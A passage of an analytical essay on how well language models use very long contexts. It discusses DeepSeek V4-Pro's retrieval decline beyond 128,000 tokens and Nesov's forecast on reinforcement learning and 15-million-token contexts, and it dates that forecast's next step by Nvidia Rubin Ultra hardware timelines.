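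The decline in V4-Pro's retrieval beyond 128,000 tokens counts somewhat against that explanation, since DeepSeek had trained the model on much longer sequences. DeepSeek may have done too little training at full length, so Amodei could still be right. A convincing test would vary only the amount of training on long sequences and show whether the decline disappears. Even the engineering solution has a drawback, because, as Patel pointed out, a developer who trains on longer texts can use fewer of them for the same computing budget.

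In 2025 Nesov made a prediction that could be proved wrong, which is rare in this debate. He expected reinforcement learning to teach models to use very long contexts, and wrote that if usable context failed to improve, the first public signs of failure would probably appear in 2026. Those signs haven't clearly appeared. Claude Opus 4.6 made a large gain on retrieval at a million tokens, although Opus 4.7 lost much of it. Fern's weakness at connecting facts doesn't show that a large developer tried and failed, because Fern comes from a small one. But these results don't do much to confirm Nesov's prediction either, since his target was 15 million tokens.

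His next date depends on hardware. He expected Nvidia to launch the Rubin Ultra rack, with 147 TB of memory, in 2027, data centres to have it in 2028, and models trained on it to follow in 2029. If the reported delay of the launch to 2028 is right, the later two dates probably move back a year as well. If Nvidia also cuts the memory per chip, the racks will have perhaps a quarter of the memory he expected.
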